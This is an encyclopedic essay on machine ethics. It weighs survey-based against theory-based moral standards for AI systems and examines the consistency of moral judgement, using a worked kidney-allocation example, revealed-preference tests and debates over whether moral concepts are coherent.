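# Consistency of moral judgement and the choice of ethical theory in machine ethics

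## Machine ethics and two sources of moral standards

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial systems decide by moral standards, and of which standards those should be. It lies between computer science and moral philosophy and took shape as a research field in the 2000s. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish it from the older field of computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers rather than what the machines themselves do.

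The name "machine ethics" can suggest that the machine has to be a moral being, and some philosophers distrust it for that reason. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a weak notion of an ethical machine covers systems that nobody would normally say have an ethics, since they do not reflect on anything, while a strong notion may currently cover no systems. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor (2009) distinguished "full" ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will as adult humans do, from "explicit" ones, which process information about what is at stake in a situation and work out what should be done. He advised the field to pursue the more modest goal of explicit agents and leave the metaphysical questions open. That seems right for the question of standards. A program that decides which patient gets treatment first affects those patients whether or not it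 understands anything, so someone has to settle what counts as a good decision.

### Why these systems need moral standards

Kidney exchange is a good example because even this seemingly logistical task requires a moral standard. Donors are scarce and must be compatible with patients, and an algorithm can search for the best set of matches. The obvious goal is to arrange as many transplants as possible. But Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out in *Computational ethics* that several sets of matches can reach the same maximum, and each set gives the kidneys to different people. The algorithm will still pick one. Breaking ties in favour of patients in better general health may look reasonable, but it could push poorer patients down the list, because they tend to have more additional illnesses. Drawing lots would avoid that, but a lottery also applies a moral standard, because it treats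 urgency and waiting time as irrelevant.

The same difficulty arises, less visibly, in systems that give advice. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots, on dilemmas in which fairness competes with loyalty. The models consistently rated fairness as morally right but predicted that people would lean more towards loyalty. Their own decisions followed fairness. This ranking is a moral position that users may not share, and those who ask a chatbot what to do about a friend receive it as advice.

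Ordinary product safety does not cover such cases. Allen, Wallach and Smit illustrated this with a toaster. If it catches fire, it is defective, and engineers know what would count as fixing it. But a matching program that passes over a patient may be working exactly as its designers intended.

### Taking standards from people or from a theory

One source of moral standards is the judgements people actually make. In this human-centred approach, designers ask people about cases, observe what they decide, or train a system on records of their judgements. Many of these judgements are moral intuitions, which people form about a case without working them out from a principle. Awad and colleagues describe how this approach can be used to allocate kidneys. Researchers first ask members of the public which features of a patient should matter (such as urgency) and which should not (such as race).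 They then present pairs of patients with different profiles, ask who should get the kidney, and have a system learn from the answers how much weight people give to each feature. Finally, they correct the weights towards what people would choose without ignorance, confusion or bias, so the resulting standard is based on people's answers but can differ from them.

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, call it natural to implement human morality in machines, since the machines will enter human society and have to uphold human values. But what people judge to be right is a fact about people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the standard distinction between descriptive ethics, which studies such facts, and prescriptive ethics, which concerns what people should do. Anyone who builds a machine on survey answers is using descriptive findings as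 prescriptive standards, and needs to justify doing so.

The alternative, the theory-led approach, is to have the machine follow an ethical theory that philosophers have defended by argument. Charisi and colleagues write that the purpose of a moral theory is to supply a consistent and coherent system that identifies an action unambiguously as good or bad, which is close to what a programmer needs. They caution that philosophers developed the existing theories for human agents, and that it is unclear how far these theories carry over to artificial ones. They also find the theories ambiguous in what they recommend, because so much depends on context. One response would be to develop a new theory for machines alone, like the three laws that Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories, but much of his fiction shows how those laws go wrong.

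The choice of source can change what a machine does. In 2016 Germany set up a commission on the ethics of autonomous vehicles, which prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom a car should save at another's expense. Awad and colleagues compare this rule with research on public opinion, which found that people were typically willing to spare the young over the old. The commission did not derive its rule from a single ethical theory, but a car that followed it would sometimes hit different people than one that followed public opinion.

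### "Top-down" and "bottom-up" are ways of building

Much of the literature sorts systems into "top-down" and "bottom-up", labels that became standard through *Artificial morality* (2005), a paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach on strategies for implementing moral behaviour. The labels describe how a moral standard gets into the machine, which can vary independently of where the standard came from. "Top-down" therefore does not mean theory-led, and "bottom-up" does not mean human-centred, although the early definitions encourage that reading. Wallach (2007), for example, wrote in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that a comprehensive ethical theory defines the control architecture of a top-down system, whereas bottom-up systems rely on learning, development or simulated evolution.

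A reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards, is built bottom-up, but somebody has to define the rewards. A designer who rewards it for increasing total well-being has given it a utilitarian standard through learning. Nallur (2020) notes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that designers must still write the function that scores outcomes, even though this sort of learning seems to free them from taking an ethical stance. Conversely, a programmer can just as easily take the weights from a public survey on kidneys and write them into a fixed formula, which would be human-centred and top-down.

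Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who were among the first to build such systems, combine ethical theory and human judgement more thoroughly. According to their project's website, *Machine Ethics*, they begin with cases on which there is general agreement, identify the ethically relevant features and the corresponding duties, derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and install the principle in a system. One of their programs advised nurses on patients who refuse treatment. It took its duties from a well-known theory of biomedical ethics and learned how to weigh them from examples of human judgement.

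Separating how a moral machine is built from where its standards come from also helps in reading arguments for top-down or bottom-up approaches. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends them because they make a machine's behaviour predictable and its decisions open to scrutiny. These advantages come from using explicit rules, so rules distilled from a survey would share them. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Stenseke argues for developing moral machines "bottom-up" with close attention to the human practices in which they will operate. Here "bottom-up" covers both a claim about method and a claim about where to look for standards, and a reader could accept either without the other.

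### The main theories

Four theories, or families of theory, supply most of the candidates for a theory-led machine.

According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. Act utilitarians apply this test to each act, while rule utilitarians apply it to general rules and require people to follow the best ones.

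Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, holds that an act is wrong if the agent could not will its principle as a law for everyone, or if it uses people merely as means. Kant called this principle a maxim. It includes the agent's aim, so someone who tries to mislead a stranger but gives correct directions by mistake has still acted wrongly. Kant's theory belongs to deontology, the family of views that hold that duties and rules determine what is right.

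Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character. The right act is what a person with virtues such as courage, honesty and benevolence would do, and the theory offers no formula for working this out.

Contractualism bases right and wrong on principles that people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, and argued that they would protect the worst-off. This reasoning leads towards maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best.

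In easy cases these views tend to agree. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of a woman who steps in when teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway. A consequentialist approves because the misery she spares him outweighs the amusement the teenagers lose, a deontologist because she fulfils a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she shows benevolence and courage.

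### What the first systems used

Tolmeijer and colleagues then drew on 49 papers to classify the ethical machines that researchers had built or specified in some detail. Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged which type of ethical theory each machine used. About half used a single type. Of these, fifteen were deontological and nine were consequentialist, nearly all of them act utilitarian. Two were particularist, meaning they judged each case by its own features and treated general principles as rules of thumb at most. No machine relied on virtue ethics alone.

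Only about a quarter of the systems combined two or more types of theory. This surprised Tolmeijer and colleagues, since earlier researchers had argued that no single classical theory would be enough. However, a designer who combines two theories needs a way to settle conflicts between them if they have equal standing, or must decide when to consult the second if the first takes priority. One theory had priority in seven of the twelve combined systems, and in six of those it was the deontological one. Such a program might follow its rules and turn to maximising well-being only where the rules conflict.

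These figures are now dated. Only about a tenth of the papers used a pure learning approach, and the survey's selection favoured explicitly programmed theories over work that gathered human judgements. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, became prominent later. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how common the human-centred approach has become, though it is a good record of what theory-led builders chose.

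The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues is sceptical of using folk morality, the moral concepts and judgements of people without training in ethical theory, as a benchmark for machines. Folk morality varies between cultures, and a single country can split roughly in half over abortion or euthanasia. Even widely shared judgements can be wrong, as when large parts of the world accepted slavery. A designer who wants to use folk morality must also decide whose values to include, how to measure them and how to combine them into one standard. Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that builders should start from ethical theories combined with the ethics of the particular domain, and only then examine whether users accept the results and how far those results depart from social norms. But they also acknowledge that experts in ethics disagree deeply and that no single classical theory captures human morality.

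Most of these objections concern disagreement between people, or the chance that everyone is wrong together. The objection from inconsistency is in one way more basic, because if a single person's judgements conflict, even a machine that served only that person would lack a clear standard to learn. The closest concern in the survey is the one about measurement.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the practical problem, since moral dilemmas are rare in ordinary life and people largely agree about decent behaviour. This is a fair point about household robots, but it is less reassuring for organ allocation, where there is always a shortage and giving a kidney to one patient means not giving it to another.

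### The kidney case

The following fictional case uses round numbers chosen to make the considerations conflict. One kidney is available, and two patients are medically compatible with it.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained if the transplant succeeds | 15 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Expected years gained | 9 | 8 |
| Years expected without the transplant | 5, on dialysis | 2 |
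| Time already spent waiting | 1 year | 6 years |
| Dependent children | none | two |

The expected gain is the number of years gained multiplied by the chance of gaining them, which is 0.6 × 15 = 9 years for A and 0.8 × 10 = 8 years for B. These years are in addition to those each patient could expect without a transplant, and a failed transplant leaves the patient no worse off than no transplant. The system that allocates the kidney has all the information in the table and no other information about the two patients.

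Making a defensible decision from this table requires answering three questions. The first is whether inconsistency undermines the human-centred approach. If the same people favour A on one day and B on another, or change their minds when a description mentions the children first, it is unclear what a system trained on their answers has learned. The second is whether the theories do any better, or also leave the case open or give answers that shift with how a designer describes the options. The third is whether anyone can justify preferring one theory to its rivals. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral consistency in language models, rightly distinguishes applying a framework coherently from choosing which framework to adopt. A machine could apply a mistaken theory with perfect consistency, so the choice of theory needs a separate justification.

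## What it means for moral judgements to be consistent

People call a moral judge (anyone who makes moral judgements) inconsistent for at least five reasons. Her principles may contradict each other. She may treat two like cases differently. Her verdict may change when someone rewords the same facts, or when she meets the same case again a month later. Her trade-offs may also conflict, as when she puts Ann ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carl, and Carl ahead of Ann. These failures are largely independent, and some matter more than others to someone who wants a machine to copy her judgements.

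### Consistency without agreement or correctness

A transplant official who wants patients to suffer could meet all five demands and still make monstrous decisions. He estimates how much misery each refusal would cause and chooses the one that would cause the most. In the kidney case he refuses B, who would probably die within two years and leave two children, so the kidney goes to A. He has only one principle, so his principles cannot conflict. He treats like cases alike, ignores the wording of the file and gives the same answer every time. His ranking cannot be circular, because it comes from a single number.

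Consistency is also different from agreement. An official who always chooses the largest expected gain gives the kidney to A, and one who always chooses the longest wait gives it to B, but both can be consistent. The entire staff of a hospital could agree on every verdict and still be inconsistent, because the same misleading form sways them all. Even when every voter is consistent, a majority vote can produce a cycle.

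Inconsistency is still evidence of error. If a judge favours patient A under one description of a case and patient B under another description of the same facts, at least one of her verdicts is wrong, unless neither patient has the better claim.

### When principles conflict

A moral dilemma in the strict sense is a situation in which someone ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a moral code can lead people into dilemmas without contradicting itself. On her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The definition mirrors the one for sentences in logic, which are consistent if they could all be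 true together.

The rules "give the kidney to the patient who would gain the most years" and "give the kidney to the patient who has waited longest" conflict in the kidney case because A would gain more years and B has waited longer. This conflict comes from the facts about the patients. If the patient who had waited longest were always the one who would gain the most years, a doctor could always follow both rules. But no doctor could follow both "carry out at least one transplant" and "never carry out a transplant", whatever the facts were.

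Marcus's test is easy to pass, perhaps too easy. The rules "tell every patient the prognosis" and "tell no patient the prognosis" pass it because people could obey both in a world without patients, even though the rules seem plainly contradictory. To exclude that pair, a designer would have to restrict the test to worlds that contain patients.

The better-known objection is practical. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, accepts Marcus's logical point but thinks it does not help anyone who actually faces a dilemma. For example, a defence attorney must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could easily meet both duties if clients never lied under oath, but knowing this does not help her once her client has lied. McConnell suspects that philosophers who wanted to rule out dilemmas, such as Kant and John Stuart Mill, wanted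 not only consistency but also a theory that always guides action. A theory fails to do this if it recommends incompatible actions or recommends nothing at all.

Marcus replied that a moral code can still guide action if it includes a second-order principle that people should avoid situations in which their duties conflict. Greenspan (1983) summarises this reply using the case of a doctor with two patients who need him equally. A transplant service can follow such a principle by recruiting more donors, or by settling in advance which rule takes priority. The reply is a good one for institutions that can plan ahead, but it does little for the doctor who already has two patients and can save only one, and an allocation program is in the same position whenever it runs.

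Other philosophers have tried to derive a contradiction from dilemmas directly. Suppose the doctor ought to save each patient but cannot save both. It seems to follow that she ought to save both, which in turn seems to imply that she can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of dilemmas have responded by rejecting one of these steps. Bernard Williams rejected the move from "each" to "both", and E. J. Lemmon rejected the move from "ought" to "can". Opponents of dilemmas can say instead that the doctor's only duty is to save one patient or the other, just as few people would blame a rescuer who could reach only one of two drowning swimmers. On that view, a machine would be permitted to draw lots. The contradiction follows only if both steps hold, so anyone who calls the code itself inconsistent has to defend them first.

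### Like cases, other words, other days

A judge who gives the kidney to B rather than A must choose the same way between any other two patients with the same facts, unless she can point to a further difference that matters morally, which a name or birthday does not. Almost everyone accepts this demand, but it has little content until somebody decides which differences matter. Suppose two patients differ only in that one has children. A judge who thinks having children should affect the choice will see two different cases, while one who thinks it should not will see two like cases and want a way of choosing between them that ignores the children.

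People can therefore easily mistake sensitivity to circumstances for inconsistency. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people how a country should end a war when bombing more civilians would save more soldiers. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In other versions, the civilians had supported it or the soldiers had volunteered. Someone who accepts more civilian deaths when the civilians supported the war has a reason for changing her answer. Guzmán and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the change. With the numbers held fixed, they expected a coherent judge to sacrifice at least as many civilians when they had supported the war as when they had opposed it.

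Their versions differ in the facts, whereas a framing effect is a change of judgement that comes from wording or order while the morally relevant facts stay the same. The kidney table gives A a 60 per cent chance of success. A form that listed a 40 per cent chance of failure would contain the same information, so a judge who switched from A to B after reading it would show a framing effect.

However, not every difference between question formats is a contradiction. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), the language model GPT-4o rarely chose actions that expressed the value of sanctity when it had several options, yet agreed with such actions comparatively often when it saw them alone. A person could consistently do the same by approving of an action but ranking others above it. The answers of another model, Llama-3-70b, are harder to reconcile, because it often chose actions that expressed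 respect for authority when it had several options but disagreed with them when it saw them alone.

Researchers test stability over time by presenting the same case in the same words on a later occasion. Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer. A person with a high score can still be prone to framing effects, because she may react to a given wording in the same way for years. A low score is not always a fault, since she may have learned something about dialysis in the meantime or come across a better argument. Changes are worrying when she has no reason for them, such as a different verdict at the end of a long shift.

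### Trade-offs that run in a circle

The remaining requirement concerns how a judge weighs one good against another across several choices. Mainly, these judgements must be transitive, which means that a judge who ranks x no lower than y, and y no lower than z, must also rank x no lower than z. Rules that seem sensible can violate this requirement.

Suppose a hospital adopts the rule that the patient with more expected years of survival gets the kidney, unless the gap is under two years, in which case the patient who has waited longer gets it. The exception has a reasonable motive, since survival estimates are rough and a small gap may mean nothing. In the original kidney case, the rule clearly favours B, who has waited longer, because A's advantage is only one year.

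| | Expected years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 8.5 | 3 |
| Z | 7 | 5 |

X and Y are 1.5 years apart, so the longer wait decides and Y ranks above X. Y and Z are also 1.5 years apart, so Z ranks above Y. But X and Z are 3 years apart, which is too far apart for the exception to apply, so X ranks above Z. Whichever patient gets the kidney, the rule ranks another patient higher.

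If the hospital compares two patients and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on the order, and the last patient to enter always gets the kidney. Y beats X but then loses to Z, Z beats Y but then loses to X, and X beats Z but then loses to Y. Yet the rule treats like cases alike, is unaffected by wording, never changes and gives exactly one verdict for each of these pairs, so checking the other four demands would not reveal the problem.

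The cycle arises because the rule ignores small gaps even when they add up to a large one. A points system avoids this. If each expected year of survival counts for one point and each year of waiting for half a point, X scores 10.5, Y scores 10 and Z scores 9.5. If a year of waiting counts for a full point, the scores are 11, 11.5 and 12, and the order reverses. Neither weighting produces a cycle, because numbers can always be ranked from highest to lowest. But the hospital has to decide exactly how much a year of waiting is worth in years of survival, which its original rule allowed it to avoid.

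Economists have a more general test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), for choices in which people divide a budget between goods. Suppose a clinic has 12 hours of specialist time a day. On Monday an adult takes 1 hour to treat and a child takes 2, and the clinic treats 2 adults and 5 children. It could have treated 5 adults and 2 children in 9 hours, and one more of each in the remaining 3. If treating more patients is always better, Monday's choice implies that the clinic strictly prefers treating 2 adults and 5 children to treating 5 adults and 2 children. On Tuesday the equipment is different, so an adult takes 2 hours and a child takes 1. The clinic now treats 5 adults and 2 children, although 2 adults and 5 children would have taken only 9 hours, so Tuesday's choice implies the opposite preference.

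In words, GARP requires that if a person's choices rank one combination at least as high as another, directly or through a chain of other choices, then no choice of theirs ranks the other strictly above it. To put this in symbols, let xᵢ be the combination chosen on occasion i and pᵢ the prices on that occasion, so that pᵢ · xⱼ is what the combination xⱼ would have cost at the time. In the notation of *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026):

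- xᵢ R⁰ xⱼ if pᵢ · xⱼ ≤ pᵢ · xᵢ (the person chose xᵢ when xⱼ cost no more);
- xᵢ P⁰ xⱼ if pᵢ · xⱼ < pᵢ · xᵢ (the person chose xᵢ when xⱼ cost strictly less);
- xᵢ R xⱼ if a chain of R⁰ comparisons leads from xᵢ to xⱼ;
- GARP: if xᵢ R xⱼ, then not xⱼ P⁰ xᵢ.

For the clinic, the "prices" are hours per patient. On each day, the clinic's choice took 12 hours, when the other day's choice would have taken 9. So x₁ P⁰ x₂ and x₂ P⁰ x₁, which violates the axiom.

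GARP matters because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that choices satisfy GARP exactly when a person could have made them by maximising a well-behaved utility function, meaning a score for each combination that rises as the amounts rise. Without the assumption that more is better, any set of choices would pass, because a person indifferent between everything could have made them.

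Guzmán and colleagues applied this test to moral judgement. In their war dilemma, the "goods" are civilians spared and soldiers saved, and the number of soldiers saved by sacrificing one civilian varies between scenarios, as a price would. A judge who gives no weight to soldiers' lives spares every civilian in every scenario and never violates GARP, and a judge who gives no weight to civilians' lives never violates it either. The test can therefore show whether a judge applies a stable set of weights, but not whether those weights are morally acceptable.

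A violation of consistency also does not reveal its cause. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the same inconsistent purchases. The buyer may have had stable preferences and pursued them badly, or the preferences may have changed between purchases. On the second reading, the apparent incoherence in the buyer's trade-offs is a lack of stability over time.

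### Options on a par

A third possibility is that the judge had no definite ranking to begin with. Economists usually assume that preferences are transitive and also complete, which means that for any two options, a person considers one at least as good as the other. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) names indecision, or the lack of well-defined preferences, as one possible source of GARP violations.

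Moral judgements that leave some options unranked need not be defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts an example from Joseph Raz, in which somebody must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

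A small improvement to one option can distinguish parity from indifference. Suppose a judge studies the kidney table and concludes that neither patient has the better claim. A's chance of success then rises from 60 to 61 per cent, which raises the expected gain from 9 to 9.15 years, and nothing else changes. The judge agrees that A's claim is slightly stronger than it was. If the two claims had been exactly equal, A's would now have to be the stronger. So if she still thinks that neither patient has the better claim, she was not indifferent.

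This rules out equality, but it does not establish parity. John Broome's rival explanation is that "better" is vague, like "bald", and that it is indeterminate which patient has the better claim. Or there may be a definite answer that the judge does not know. Chang also has to show that the options are comparable at all, so she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang finds it implausible that one small difference in creativity could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so she concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. The assumption about small differences is the weak point, since similar reasoning seems to prove that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains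 are removed one at a time.

The practical consequence does not depend on how this dispute is settled. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. A judge who sees A and B this way can choose A on Monday and B on Thursday without contradicting herself. She would contradict herself only if she also said on Monday that A was better and on Thursday that B was better. Amartya Sen's account of justified choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "maximization", supports her because it requires only that the chosen option is not worse than any other.

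This freedom has a limit when choices follow one another. Suppose A has a 61 per cent chance of success and the judge gives the kidney to B, which is permissible. A delay then lowers A's chance to 60 per cent. The judge reconsiders and gives the kidney to A, which is also permissible. Each choice was permissible by itself, but the result is worse than if she had given the kidney to A at the start. A judge with an incomplete ranking therefore needs to consider her earlier choices about the same kidney.

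### What a machine would copy

How much each failure matters depends on whether the machine is built from the judge's principles or only from her verdicts. If engineers write her principles into a program as rules, they have to remove any outright contradiction, because the program cannot both do and not do the same thing. For a dilemma, they only have to add a way to break the deadlock. If a system learns only from her verdicts, contradictions between her principles affect it only if they show up in those verdicts.

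Treating like cases unequally is more serious, because it gives the patients she passed over a legitimate complaint. A system that copies her decisions can also make the problem worse. If she sometimes favoured patients for a reason missing from the records, such as their accent, the system may use a recorded feature that correlates with it, such as postcode, to favour patients systematically.

Framing effects can influence even a system that receives patients as rows of numbers and never reads a description. The system learns from the answers of a judge who did read descriptions, so the wording of the original questionnaire becomes a permanent part of its standard. A language model that reads case notes may also learn the judge's sensitivity to wording.

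Random variation from day to day does less harm, because it tends to average out over many answers. Averaging goes wrong when the judge has changed her mind for a good reason, since the system then learns a mixture of her present view and one she has abandoned. Averaging also misrepresents parity. If she chooses A half the time and B the other half, she appears indifferent, and a system that treats her as indifferent will let one extra percentage point decide who gets the kidney. Designers can reduce this risk by letting her answer that neither patient has the better claim.

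A system that gives every patient a score cannot reproduce the cycle among X, Y and Z, so it must depart from at least one of the judge's three verdicts, and she may never learn which. If a system instead copies her choices pair by pair, it will reproduce the cycle, and the kidney will go to whichever patient the program compares last.

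## Whether ordinary moral concepts are coherent

Some philosophers suspect that moral concepts such as harm, intention and responsibility are incoherent, which would be a problem even for a judge whose verdicts never changed with the wording of a case or the day. A concept is incoherent if the rules for using it conflict, so that anyone who followed them all would have to both apply it and withhold it in the same case. "Round square" is a simple example. If "wrong" were incoherent in this way, designers could not solve the problem by questioning people more carefully, because no set of answers would fit all the rules.

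### Intention and the chairman

Most people think that harming someone on purpose is worse than harming them by accident. This suggests that a judge should establish what someone intended before deciding how much blame they deserve. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found signs that people do not follow this order.

He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version is almost the same, except that the programme helps the environment. Of the people who read about harm, 82 per cent said that the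 chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77 per cent said that he did not help it intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 other people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders a squad to the top, knowing that this will put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire or, in the other version, take them out of it. In the first version, 77 per cent said that he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while in the second, 70 per cent said that he did not intentionally take them out of danger. The pattern, now known as the Knobe effect, is therefore not limited to stories about companies and pollution.

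People also rated how much blame or praise each man deserved, from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave higher ratings were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that readiness to blame may explain the difference in how people use the word "intentional". If so, a designer who wants a machine to work out blame from intention has a problem, because the judgements of intention in its training data already depend partly on blame. But the correlation doesn't show which judgement came first. People may have blamed the chairman more because they already thought he had acted intentionally.

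The results do not show that anyone contradicted themselves, since each person read only one version. A coherent rule also fits both sets of answers: someone brings about a bad side effect intentionally if he foresees it and goes ahead anyway, but a good one only if he aims at it. One rationale for this rule is that a chairman who foresees harm has a reason to stop and decides to override it, whereas a foreseen benefit gives him no such reason.

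The effect may also come from how people use the word "intentionally" rather than from their concept of intentional action. According to *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, some explanations appeal to that concept and others do not. One of the latter is that people may avoid saying the chairman harmed the environment "unintentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. In a reply to two critics, Adams and Steadman, Knobe noted that they did not dispute his claim about ordinary language. He had already allowed in the original paper that people might call side effects intentional when they are not. However, after reading an earlier version of that paper, the philosopher Alfred Mele retracted his claim that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional.

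Designers can partly avoid this problem by not using the word "intentionally". A rule against "intentionally harming" people will prohibit more if the machine learns the word's meaning from ordinary speakers than if it learns it from Mele's earlier analysis. A rule that refers to harm the machine aims at, or to harm it foresees, is less ambiguous.

### Causing and being responsible

Moral judgements also seem to affect what people count as a cause. Miller (2009), in a review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 2*, describes a case in which two employees log on to a computer at the same moment and it crashes. It would have kept running if either had stayed off, but the company had forbidden one of them to log on. People tend to say that this employee caused the crash. Julia Driver, a contributor to the volume, suggested that people may be responding to what is abnormal rather than to what is forbidden.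 Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser devised a case to separate the two explanations and found little support for hers.

Driver also defends the principle that people are morally responsible for an event only if something they did or failed to do caused it. If people decide who caused the crash partly by asking who broke a rule, they cannot treat causation as a neutral fact when working out responsibility. This is still not a contradiction. An investigator who names arson as the cause of a fire knows that the fire also needed oxygen, and mentions the arson because somebody should have prevented it. But a program that traces physical causes will find that both employees caused the crash. If its designers also train it on ordinary statements about causes, it may mix two senses of "cause".

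### Whether "wrong" states a fact

People who call an act wrong may think they are stating a fact or something closer to an opinion. Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, reviews research on which of these ordinary people think they are doing. In a typical study, participants read a moral statement, such as one condemning racial discrimination. They say whether it is true, false or a matter of opinion, and whether one side must be mistaken if two people disagree about it. Researchers classify participants as objectivists about the statement if they call it true or false and think one side must be mistaken.

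Goodwin and Darley (2008) found that people generally treat moral claims as much more objective than matters of taste and slightly less objective than matters of fact. But Americans tend to see politically controversial issues, such as abortion and assisted suicide, as less objective than other moral issues. Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) found that when two people from the same culture disagreed about a moral question, participants usually thought one of them must be mistaken. They were more willing to say that both could be right when the two came from different cultures.

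Little of this is contradictory. Someone can consistently believe that torture is wrong everywhere and that rules about modest dress depend on the society. Khoo and Knobe (2018) came closer to finding a contradiction. In some of the conflicts they studied, people said that two speakers disagreed but that neither had to be saying anything incorrect. However, people also speak of disagreement when they want different things, as when a couple disagree about where to go on holiday. Fisher and colleagues (2017) found a pattern that is harder to defend, because the number of correct answers to a moral question should not depend on why people are arguing about it. People who argued to learn tended to think that a controversial moral issue had more than one correct answer, while people who argued to win leaned towards a single one.

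Hopster warns against drawing strong conclusions from these surveys. Respondents can interpret some questions in several ways, and the researchers' test for objectivity is looser than the one many philosophers use. For example, a respondent could meet it while believing that moral claims are true only because of what people think.

The issue matters in practice when a designer combines many people's answers into one standard. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents would give the kidney to A and 40 per cent to B. If there is a correct answer, at least 40 per cent are wrong, and the designer has reason to look for the source of the error. If the answer is relative to a culture, both groups may be right by their own standards, and combining their answers could produce a standard that neither group accepts.

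### Loeb's argument from meaning

The philosopher Don Loeb argued in 2008 that moral words may have no coherent meaning at all. He called the position moral incoherentism. From the accounts of his critics and reviewers, the argument has five steps:

1. An account of what moral words mean must capture what ordinary people think and say when they use them.
2. Ordinary use contains conflicting elements. For example, people may use moral words to state facts and also to do something incompatible with stating facts.
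3. No coherent account fits this use well enough to give the words a meaning. Philosophers can tidy up some confusion, but if they leave out most of what people think and say, they have changed the subject.
4. Words without a coherent meaning do not refer to anything in particular.
5. So moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, is in serious trouble.

Loeb suspected that careful research would reveal the conflict in usage, and thought there was already some evidence of it, but he did not claim to have established the facts. According to Miller, Loeb thought people were pulled both ways on whether morality is objective, whether judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation to avoid it, and whether duties can outweigh good consequences. The surveys lend some support to the claim about objectivity, but the variation they show is a conflict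 only if the same people mean to apply one standard throughout.

Gill gives roughly this reply in *Meta-ethical variability, incoherence, and error*. He accepts that people sometimes use moral words to state facts and sometimes do not, and that neither use is the primary one. But he denies that this makes their thinking confused, provided the situations are "semantically insulated", so that the commitments of one use do not carry over to the other. He compares moral words with "happy". A man can call his neighbour happy because she is laughing, and later say she is not happy, since her life is going badly, without contradicting himself.

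This is a good defence of the speakers, but it is less helpful to a designer. Training one system on moral statements from courtrooms, jokes and family arguments mixes uses that speakers keep apart. The system would need to learn which use belongs to which setting, so the data must include enough information about each statement's setting.

Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry*, objects to the first step instead. Suppose researchers show someone who doubts that God exists, meaning an all-powerful and all-good creator, that most people now use "God exists" to mean that there is love and mystery in the world. She would have to reword her doubt, but she would have no less reason for it, and the finding would not show that it was confused. Sayre-McCord argues that mixed usage of "wrong" likewise does not show that people who ask serious questions about right and wrong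 are confused. Philosophers are trying to explain what people do when they genuinely engage in moral thought, and not everyone who uses moral words is doing that.

Sayre-McCord also separates two meanings of incoherentism. Moral words might express an incoherent concept, like "round square", or they might express no concept at all. The difference matters because people who use a word with no fixed concept do not contradict themselves when their uses vary. He concedes that what others mean is evidence about what we mean, since nobody learns to think and speak alone, and that research might end up supporting some form of incoherentism.

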